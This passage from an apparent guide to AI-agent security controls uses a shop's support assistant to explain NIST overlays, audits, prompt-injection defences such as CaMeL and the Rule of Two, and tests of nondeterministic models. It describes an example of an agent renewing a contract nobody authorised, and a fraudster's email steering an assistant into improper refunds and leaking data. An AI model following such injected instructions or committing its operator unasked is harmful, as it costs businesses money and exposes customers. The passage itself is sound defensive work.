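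But access limits can't prevent every ordinary mistake, because an agent can do harm with permissions its task requires. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a case in which an agent copied a folder and then deleted the original. Some of the files were only placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies contained nothing. Codex and Claude Code each lost the files in all three runs. The agent needed permission to copy and delete, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with its access. The missing control was a check that the copies contained data before the agent deleted the original folder.

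## What must a control state to be specific enough to use?

A control is specific enough to use if two competent auditors examining the same system would agree on whether the control is working. Published controls rarely meet that standard on their own. NIST built its main catalogue expecting organisations to complete the wording themselves, and the AI versions it is now drafting still leave most of that work to them. Guidance from MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and three US agencies supplies some of the missing parts.

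### How a standard control becomes specific

Each control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* has a statement of what the organisation must do, followed by a discussion that explains it and gives examples. NIST lets organisations use the discussion "as needed", but assessors judge a control against the "completed control statement". So although the discussion may help an auditor interpret a control, an organisation that ignores a suggestion there has not necessarily failed the control.

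A control statement is complete once the organisation has filled in its blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. For example, control AU-4 requires enough storage for audit logs to meet "organization-defined audit record retention requirements". Until the organisation defines those requirements, nobody can say how much storage is enough. If the online shop with the support assistant decides to keep logs for 12 months, and they grow by 2 gigabytes a month, it needs 24 gigabytes of storage, and an auditor can check whether it has that much.

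NIST also lets an organisation change a control in two other ways, iteration and refinement. Iteration means using the same control several times with different values, so the shop could keep refund logs for years and chat logs for 90 days. Refinement means adding detail about how the organisation will carry out the control.

Refinement is especially useful for AI because some of the most relevant controls have no blank to fill in. One is AC-6, least privilege. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires organisations to give users, and software acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". A shop that wants a refund limit therefore has to add one to the control's text.

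Filling in a blank does not always make a control clear. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, fills in many of the blanks for its suppliers. One optional addition to AC-6 requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for everything else, but leaves blank which functions these are. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills in "all security functions". Suppliers can no longer leave some functions out, but two auditors could still disagree about what a security function is. Another control requires organisations to update their plans for fixing known weaknesses, and FedRAMP requires them to do this "at least monthly", which anyone can check against the dates on the plans.

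According to NIST, a baseline only selects a set of controls, while an overlay can also change their wording, add guidance for a particular technology and fill in their blanks. An overlay for customer-support assistants could therefore recommend a refund limit. NIST describes its planned AI overlays as a starting point and does not require organisations to use them.

### NIST's draft overlay, field by field

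The most detailed text from the overlay project so far is an outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, with two example uses: forecasting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. Its eleven sample controls share a format, and the entry for least privilege shows what each field is for.

- **Control:** the number and name from the existing catalogue, in this case AC-06, Least Privilege. An organisation that already tracks its controls by number can attach the AI guidance to a record it has.
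- **Baseline status:** whether the control is in NIST's moderate baseline. AC-06 is, so an organisation that follows the baseline should already have it and only needs to extend it to AI. The same is true of four other samples. The remaining six would be new.
- **Lifecycle phase:** model training, deployment, maintenance, or all of them continuously. AC-06 applies continuously, whereas a control on quality metrics applies to training and deployment.
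- **Assumptions:** what NIST takes for granted. For AC-06, it allows that the AI system may share the organisation's general system for managing identities and access.
- **Tailoring:** the changes for AI. NIST can recommend values for blanks, modify the requirement, add to the discussion, or suggest related controls and references. For AC-06 it only adds discussion. It extends least privilege to software identities, including AI agents, and suggests separate identities for the training process, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it.
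- **Attack identifier:** codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. AC-06 has two, and a reader can look them up to see what the control is meant to prevent.

NIST produced these entries by matching attacks in its taxonomy to controls in its catalogue, identifying which of those controls an organisation should already have, and tailoring the controls to the two uses. Slides NIST presented in May (NIST, 2026) show a similar sequence, with a notional risk assessment before the choice of controls. This method addresses a criticism from Ee and colleagues, who found that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was not specific about threats.

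### What the draft leaves open

All eleven samples add discussion, one suggests a value for a blank, and none changes the requirement itself.

The suggested value is for RA-05, a control on scanning for software vulnerabilities. The catalogue's wording, which FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment* reproduces, lets each organisation decide how often to scan. NIST suggests scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two triggers are useful because a company that scans on the first of each month could otherwise install a new model on the second and not check it for four weeks. But the third trigger still lets the organisation choose the interval, so one company could choose a week and another a year. Someone also has to decide which changes are significant.

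Much of the added discussion describes what organisations "can" do or might "consider". The entry on quality metrics mentions "acceptable levels of trust and reliability" without specifying any levels, which is very close to the "acceptable limits" that researchers criticised in NIST's framework. In the entry on data theft, the frequency of testing "may depend on" how sensitive the data is. Assessors judge each control against its statement, and the statements are unchanged, so a company could probably pass an assessment while ignoring much of the new advice.

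The draft does help to fit ordinary IT controls to AI. In one sample, NIST extends the approved configuration that an organisation keeps on record for each system to include models, machine-learning libraries and data pipelines. Without this, a company might record the settings of its servers but leave out the model that runs on them. The change closes a gap in the control's coverage, though it adds no setting or test.

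Judging the whole project by these samples would be unfair, because NIST calls them illustrative, lists 48 more controls it may include, and asked reviewers whether the level of detail was right. There are also good reasons not to prescribe one number for both a factory's maintenance forecasts and a recruiter's screening tool. NIST could still tell organisations to write down their own number and suggest a test for it.

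The assumptions may cause more trouble for small companies. NIST assumes that users of the overlay have already implemented its moderate baseline, which few small online shops will have done. NIST promises in the outline to revisit this assumption.

The finished overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to April to June 2026 in its January outline. In May, a NIST manager said the predictive AI draft would arrive in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In early December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed no draft of the planned reports, numbered NISTIR 8605, and its latest document was the January outline. NIST renamed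 the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October, after a presidential order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but did not change the documents it had already issued.

The support assistant would need two of the later volumes, because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats generative AI and AI agents as separate cases and the assistant is both.

### Threats, evidence and responses

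MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS knowledge base of attacks, started from the same NIST catalogue but organised it differently. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, divide a system into four elements:

- the environment, such as networks and storage;
- the platform, meaning the application and other software;
- the model; and
- the data used to train and tune it.

They then make a grid of threats and elements and list the relevant controls in each cell. In all, they identify 100 NIST controls that AI may affect.

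The grid lists least privilege for all four elements under the threat of disclosing sensitive information, but the phrase covers different tasks. The shop's programmers would have to limit which orders the lookup tool returns, and the shop would also have to ask the vendor which people can change the model. A single tick for "least privilege" wouldn't show which of these the shop had done, if any.

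Kressel and colleagues also describe the residual risk, meaning what could still go wrong once the controls are in place. For example, limits on access help prevent an outsider from destroying a model but do little against an employee who needs that access. Few checklists have a column for this, and readers can easily take a tick to mean that the risk is gone.

Another useful idea in *SAFE-AI* is the hybrid control, which a company and its AI supplier each carry out in part. Kressel and colleagues want the company to determine exactly who does which part. This could have helped McDonald's and Paradox.ai if each assumed the other was checking the old test account.

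*SAFE-AI* is less help with settings and proof. It leaves each organisation to tailor the controls, and its question sets are for assessors to use when interviewing system owners and other staff. An assessor can learn from an interview what the owner believes about a refund tool, but not whether the tool would reject a $5,000 request.

The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines give more detail about evidence. One control requires companies to run AI tools and plug-ins in isolated environments, so that a compromised tool can't reach other systems. Auditors are told to obtain a full inventory of the tools, compare it with other records such as design diagrams in case the company forgot to list a dangerous tool, and then inspect a sample chosen by risk. They also look for reports of attempts to break out of the isolated environment. When an audit finds a problem, they expect a repair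 plan with an owner, dates and proof of completion.

Pass marks are harder to find. For the control on filtering hostile input, the CSA's auditors check that mock attacks happen "periodically" and that someone reviews the filter's effectiveness "regularly", but the guidelines set no limit on how many attacks may get through. Another control requires mechanisms that help the model distinguish instructions from data, such as special markers around a customer's email. An auditor who finds the markers can confirm that the shop built the mechanism, but needs a separate test to show that the model ignores a fraudulent instruction inside them.

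*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is strongest on what should happen when a control fails. NIST wrote its ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies recommend that an organisation decide in advance how it will respond to defined scenarios, automate the response, be able to block or shut down an agent rapidly, and verify that its containment works before restarting the agent. They do not define "rapidly" in minutes, and they leave a standard way of scoring severity to future work.

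The agencies' definition of an incident is also too narrow for the shop. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If the shop's assistant ignores its standing instructions and, unprompted, starts paying refunds that it should have passed to staff, that could be a control incident. If it pays the same refunds because a fraudster's email told it to, the action falls outside the definition because the agencies treat it as instructed. The shop loses the same money either way, so its own rule for shutting off refunds should cover both cases.

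### The parts of a usable control

No single one of these documents sets out everything a control needs. The following list is a synthesis of them, not a published standard, and nobody appears to have tested whether controls written this way lead to fewer incidents. Its purpose is to make a control checkable. A usable control states:

- **The component.** This is the part of the system that the control limits or protects, such as the refund tool. "The AI system" is usually too broad, as the four elements in *SAFE-AI* show.
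- **The threat.** The control should describe what could go wrong and, ideally, the risk that will remain.
- **The point of enforcement.** Some particular software or person must be able to stop the action. A limit in the payment software still holds when a fraudster has fooled the model, which a line in the model's instructions may not.
- **The setting.** This does the same job as a completed blank in NIST's catalogue.
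- **The test and pass mark.** Someone must know what to try and which result counts as success. If the test depends on the model's own behaviour, the pass mark has to include a number of attempts and a tolerable failure rate.
- **The evidence.** The organisation keeps a record that lets an outsider confirm the result without relying on anyone's memory.
- **The owner.** One person is responsible for the control and has the authority to act if it fails.
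- **The trigger for retesting.** This should include events, such as a software change, as well as a date in the calendar.
- **The action on failure.** The control states what to switch off, how quickly, and what must happen before it goes back on.

A control can have all nine parts and still be a bad idea, like the tax authority's rule on changing passwords. But people can see what is wrong with an exact rule and correct it.

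### Rewriting "apply least privilege to AI systems"

The shop's support assistant is a good test of the list because "apply least privilege to AI systems" is common advice. The figures below are invented, but a real shop could get its own from a few months of records.

The first step is finding out how much access the job requires. Suppose staff used to issue 400 refunds a week, 92% of them for $50 or less. If the shop lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $50, it will pass 32 a week to staff, or about five a day. A $30 limit would reduce the loss from each fraud, but if only 75% of refunds are that small, staff would have to handle 100 a week. The shop decides $50 is a reasonable compromise.

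The control also needs a limit on the total refunded each day. The 368 smaller refunds average $20 each, which comes to about $1,050 a day, and the total on the busiest day last year was $1,700. A daily limit of $2,000 would rarely delay an honest customer.

The rewritten control looks like this:

| Part | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Component | The assistant's order lookup, refund and reply tools, and the account it uses to operate them |
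| Threat | A fraudulent email, or the model's own mistake, causes an improper refund or reveals another customer's data |
| Point of enforcement | The shop's payment software, order database and mail server |
| Setting | Refunds: at most $50, one per order, never more than the customer paid, only to the original card, and no more than $2,000 a day in total. Lookups: only orders placed from the sender's email address. Replies: only to that address. No other access. |
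| Test and pass mark | Submit ten set requests from the assistant's account; all ten must give the expected result |
| Evidence | A dated log of the requests, the results and the settings in force, kept for 12 months |
| Owner | The payments manager, or a named deputy |
| Trigger for retesting | Before launch; after any change to the tools, the account or the software that enforces the limits; and on the first working day of each month |
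| Action on failure | Switch off the affected tool within 15 minutes and pass its work to staff. Review everything it has done since the last successful test. Restart only when all ten requests give the expected result. |

In NIST's terms, the shop has iterated AC-6, using it once for each tool, and refined each version.

The ten requests are simple enough for someone with no knowledge of AI to run:

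| Request from the assistant's account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refund $50 on a $60 order | Paid |
| Refund $51 on a $60 order | Refused |
| Refund $40 on a $30 order | Refused |
| Refund an order for the second time | Refused |
| Refund $20 when the day's total is already $1,990 | Refused |
| Send a refund to a different card | Refused |
| Look up an order placed from the sender's address | Order shown |
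| Look up another customer's order by its number | Nothing shown |
| Send a reply to an address other than the sender's | Refused |
| Raise the refund limit to $500 | Refused |

Two of these requests should succeed, so that a tool that has stopped working altogether fails the test. Testers would use dummy orders in a copy of the system and check that its settings match those of the live system. One attempt at each request is enough, because ordinary software applies these limits and the test doesn't involve the model.

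Some of the details prevent specific kinds of fraud. The shop's software, not the model, gives the lookup tool the sender's address, so a customer can't look up someone else's order by claiming to be that person in the email. If a fraudster forges the address, the reply goes to the real customer. Each order allows one refund of at most $50, so taking the full $2,000 in a day would require at least 40 paid orders.

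The shop should still write down the remaining risk. None of these limits would stop a customer from persuading the assistant to refund $40 for a working kettle. If fraudsters reached the daily limit on both days of a weekend and nobody noticed until Monday, the shop could lose $4,000. It might accept that risk, or have the payment software alert the payments manager when the day's total passes $1,800. A new model from the vendor would not change the limits, but it might approve refunds more readily, so the shop should also watch the daily total after a switch.

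Suppose two auditors had visited before the shop made these changes, when the refund tool accepted requests of up to $5,000 and the lookup tool opened any order if the model supplied its number. Under the original wording, the first auditor passes the shop because the assistant has three tools, its job requires all three, and it has no access to payroll or to the shop's source code. The second auditor fails the shop because most refunds are under $50 and the assistant never needs to open another customer's order.

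Both auditors can defend their conclusions. The shop occasionally refunds a $900 sofa, so a high limit is "necessary" if the assistant's task is to handle all refunds, and excessive if its task is to handle only routine ones. Inspecting the system again would not help, because the auditors agree about what the tools can do but disagree about what the control means.

Under the rewritten control, both auditors submit a request for $51. The old tool pays it, so both fail the shop. After the programmers add the limits, the tool refuses the $51 request and handles the other nine as expected, so both auditors pass the shop on that part of the control. One of them may still think the $50 limit is too high, or that the shop should also limit how many refunds each customer can get in a month. That auditor can include this in the report as a recommendation, and the payments manager can compare the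 extra work for staff with the fraud it would prevent.

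## Which protections can be enforced outside the model?

Ordinary software enforces many protections, such as the shop's $50 refund limit, so they hold even if a fraudster completely fools the model. Others include narrow permissions, staff approval, and designs that keep untrusted text away from the assistant's tools. None of them improves the model's judgement, and many make an assistant less useful. But they are much more dependable than the common checklist item "validate inputs", which works well for a web form but badly for a language model.

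### Why filtering the input is unreliable

Validating an input means checking it before the system acts on it. A date field can reject anything that isn't a date, but no comparable rule exists for the text of a customer's email. A customer might reasonably write "please ignore my last message and refund the kettle instead", which looks a lot like a crude attack.

Security staff may expect a better fix because they have one for a similar problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command in advance and leave a slot for the surname. The database treats whatever goes into the slot as a value, never as a command.

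Language models have no such slot, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model receives the shop's standing instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the email or train the model to prioritize the shop's instructions. These measures make attacks harder but don't create a firm boundary, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

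David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has real authority and an outsider can trick it into misusing that authority. Lists of forbidden phrases won't prevent this, because an attacker can always find new wording. Buyers should be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

Test results support this scepticism about filters. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a filter that blocked every attack in a fixed set but cut the share of ordinary tasks an assistant completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the filter, 8.2% succeeded. Less restrictive methods interfere less with ordinary tasks but also stop fewer attacks. In *NOMOS* (2026), 46.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended assistant, compared with 36.5% when the software marked the untrusted text and 31.9% when it repeated the user's request.

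Some newer models resist most known attacks without a filter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of coding agents with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. Against three recent Claude models, no attacks succeeded with Claude Code's automatic checks, and about 0.1% succeeded without them. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with full access, was 19%. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

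Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier public competition, attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, likewise argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate for application security.

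### One malicious email

Suppose a fraudster buys a $45 kettle and emails the shop a complaint about it. In the email, the fraudster tells the shop's assistant to refund another customer's $900 sofa to a new card and to reply with that customer's address. Suppose also that the model follows both instructions, and that the shop hasn't yet limited its tools, so the assistant can open any order and refund up to $5,000 to any card. The table shows what each protection would do by itself.

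| Protection | The $900 refund | The other customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to the fraudster | Goes to the fraudster |
| The assistant can use only three tools: lookup, refund and reply | Goes to the fraudster | Goes to the fraudster |
| The tools work only on the sender's own orders | Fails | Never reaches the model |
| The refund tool pays at most $50 | Fails, but a request for $50 would succeed | Goes to the fraudster |
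| Refunds go only to the original card, and replies only to the sender | Goes to the sofa's buyer | Goes to the fraudster, who is the sender |
| Staff approve every refund | Fails if the employee notices the problem | Goes to the fraudster |
| A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a short form, and fixed software does the rest | At worst, goes to the sofa's buyer | Stays private, because the standard reply contains no address |

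The list of allowed tools doesn't stop the fraudster, who only needs tools that the assistant already has. It would help against an email that asked for a copy of the whole customer database. Some systems choose a shorter list for each task. In the comparison in *NOMOS*, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also removed tools that the tasks needed, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. The shop's assistant does the same job every day with the same three tools, so a fixed list doesn't take away anything it needs.

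Limiting the tools to the sender's own orders helps most in this example. It follows David C's recommendation that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Customers can see their own orders on the shop's website but not anyone else's, so the assistant should have the same access while it handles their email. Refunds are harder, because customers can't approve their own. Strictly applied, the recommendation would let the assistant request a refund but leave the decision to the shop's software or staff.

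The protections work best together. If the shop limits the orders, the amount and the card, the fraudster can get at most $45 back for the kettle by lying about its condition, which people also try with human staff. The refused request for the sofa is also a useful warning, because attackers often need several attempts. David C therefore advises organisations to log failed tool calls and respond to them.

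OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A control on refunds would therefore go in the payment software. The guide also warns that approving a message before it is sent does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records. If the shop made staff approve every reply but left the lookup tool unrestricted, the model would still have the other customer's address and might reveal it some other way.

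### Designs that keep untrusted text away from tools

The form-filling design in the table belongs to a family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

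| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong item on the menu |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
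| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier steps, such as the choice of database search |

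Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these patterns through ten case studies but did not measure attacks or lost tasks. One case, a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders, is close to the shop's. In the strictest version, the software compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the matching request if it is close enough. An attacker can trigger only what is on the list, but the chatbot will wrongly turn away a customer with an unusual problem.

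The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable protection with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. The shop's assistant has a narrow job, so most customers would never notice the restrictions. A personal assistant that must handle any request would lose much more functionality.

### CaMeL and the tasks it loses

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a working implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a meeting reminder.

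1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The software that runs the program labels the address as having come from the email. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these labels record both the source of each piece of data and who may read it.
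4. Before the reminder goes out, a rule in ordinary code checks the address. If it is on a trusted list, the software sends the message; otherwise, it can ask the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. An attacker might still trick the second model into returning the wrong address, which is why the fourth step matters.

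*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out a limitation of CaMeL, which is that it assumes the user's request is trustworthy. At the shop, the person writing to the assistant may be the fraudster. The shop would therefore have to treat its standing instructions as the request and every email as untrusted data. The program would then be almost the same each time, so a programmer could write it once and use the model only to read emails and draft replies.

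Researchers often test such systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks include managing email, making bank payments and booking travel. CaMeL's results vary widely:

- Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% of tasks completed.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), a test by the developers of a rival system, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival completed 59.

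The rival's developers had an interest in the outcome and had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, so the lower figure may be unfair. The set-up matters because CaMeL's first model writes its program before it sees any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave this out. The benchmark has other faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the attacker's text replaced the bill that the assistant was supposed to pay, so the assistant could not have completed the task under any defence. That problem affects scores under attack, not the attack-free scores above.

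In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran five models with and without CaMeL. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the difference. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

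On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, the drop in completed tasks was larger and affected every model. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against the system. The team had switched off the rules in step four, so the fixed program reduced task completion even without them.

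Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became obvious only after the agent saw a result. An ordinary agent can change its plan at that point, but a CaMeL agent can't. If a customer's order turned out to include a gift voucher and the shop's program had no step for vouchers, the assistant would have to pass the case to staff. In other failures, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued with the wrong data.

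Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then trusted that text. After the researchers added a separate channel for data, no attacks succeeded, and the average loss on the industrial benchmark grew by only 3.2 points. If the shop split its assistant into an email reader and a refund agent, the email reader should pass on an order number in a fixed field, not a sentence containing the customer's words.

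Other work from 2026 tries to reduce the loss in performance or extend the approach. *NOMOS* turns an organisation's written policies into automatic checks on each tool call. This lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.3 points, less than half the drop from choosing a shorter list of tools for each task. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to check a program before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen, where frontier models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. A company might accept that loss for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that tidies spreadsheets.

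*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that three measures would together eliminate a large fraction of attacks: separating instructions from data, giving agents only the access they need, and tracking where information flows. The evidence so far is consistent with that, but the prediction rests on case studies of attacks, and each measure still has unsolved technical problems.

### Meta's Rule of Two

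Few companies will build something like CaMeL themselves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data; and
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation must have "another reliable means of validation".

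Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. Developers could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require the user to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

The shop's assistant has all three properties, and it would be hard to remove one. Customers are strangers, so the shop can't trust their emails. The assistant needs order records to determine whether a refund is due, and if it couldn't pay or reply, it could only write drafts for staff. That leaves supervision or validation. The shop's payment software can reliably validate the order, the amount and the card, but not the customer's claim that a kettle is broken.

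This rule is more useful than "protect against prompt injection". Two auditors would probably agree on which of the three properties an agent has, and an agent with all three clearly needs a safeguard. They might still disagree about what counts as reliable validation. The rule also treats an agent that can refund $5 the same as one that can refund $5,000, so it can't replace the shop's own limits. Meta itself describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

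### Approvals that nobody reads

The Rule of Two and many checklists rely on human approval, which works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," people's tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

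An experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026 is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

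The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an AI classifier that reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it missed 11%, so it can't replace a fixed limit. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

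The shop can make approval more effective by asking for it less often. If staff had to approve all 400 refunds a week, they would see about 57 a day and might be clicking without reading by the end of the day. With automatic refunds up to $50, they see about five a day. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones.

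Staff also need the right information. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where it will go. The shop's approval screen should take the amount, order and card from the payment software, because a fraudster's email could influence a summary the model wrote. Even careful reviewers can miss some attacks because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, an attacker might hide stolen information in characters that don't appear on the screen.

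### Harm within the rules

A harmful action may break none of the limits. In OpenAI's example, an invoice-processing agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the price is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A lower payment limit would not fix this, so the company needs a rule that sends every new commitment to a person, however small.

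Attackers can also exploit choices that the rules allow. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's fixed plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

A fraudster could claim a refund from the shop for a kettle that works. If the email persuades the model that fills in the refund form to select "arrived broken", the software will follow its normal procedure and pay $45. Better separation between the model and the tools wouldn't help, because the false information is in the form itself. The shop could instead rely on evidence from a source the customer doesn't control, such as the courier's record of a returned parcel. Honest customers would then wait longer for their money, so the shop might require that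 evidence only for a customer's second refund in a year.

Permission rules also do little about wrong answers, such as a mistaken returns period, because the assistant gives them through normal use of its reply tool. Meta states that the Rule of Two does not cover an agent's mistakes or misinformation in its answers. An attacker can also cause wrong answers. *LivePI* (2026) points out that a check on tool calls happens only after the model has read the malicious text, which may already have influenced its answer. A filter on incoming text can therefore be a worthwhile extra layer, despite its weaknesses.

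The shop could reduce the problem by having the model choose a paragraph from the returns policy and the software paste it into the reply unchanged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, which would show only passages from the official leaflet. But they warn that a user could still manipulate it into leaving out an important passage, such as a warning about who should not take the medicine. The shop's model might likewise choose the paragraph about sale items for a customer who had paid full price, and the reply would pass every permission check.

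## How can a control be tested when the model's behaviour varies?

One request is enough to test the shop's $50 refund limit, but other rules depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the returns policy allows an automatic refund for a damaged item only if the customer's photo shows the damage. Software can check that the email includes a photo, but a model or a person has to decide whether the kettle in it is cracked. To test a rule like this, the shop has to make many attempts and estimate the failure rate, which is the share of attempts in which the control fails.

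### Why the same email can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a reply has a 90% chance of beginning with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of beginning with "Good news", about one customer in ten gets the second version, and the rest of the reply builds on that opening. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

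A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. In an experiment published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, engineers gave an open model the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. According to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason is that servers process requests from many users together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

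The order matters because computers round as they go. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Differences like this are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks. In the experiment, all 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

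The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can grow.

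Making the model fully repeatable would not solve the shop's problem. The same email would always get the same answer, but the next customer will send a different email about a different order, with a different photo. A fraudster who found an email that worked could also rely on it working again.

The vendor can change the model as well. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model "behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways". The guide's topics include approvals, refusals and instructions written for earlier models. An upgrade could therefore change the effect of the shop's standing instructions even if nobody there had edited them.

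### Why one passed test proves little

An assistant that wrongly pays one unsupported claim in five will still pass a single test 80% of the time. The best current models are far more reliable than that on simple tasks, but they are a good deal less consistent than their single-try scores suggest.

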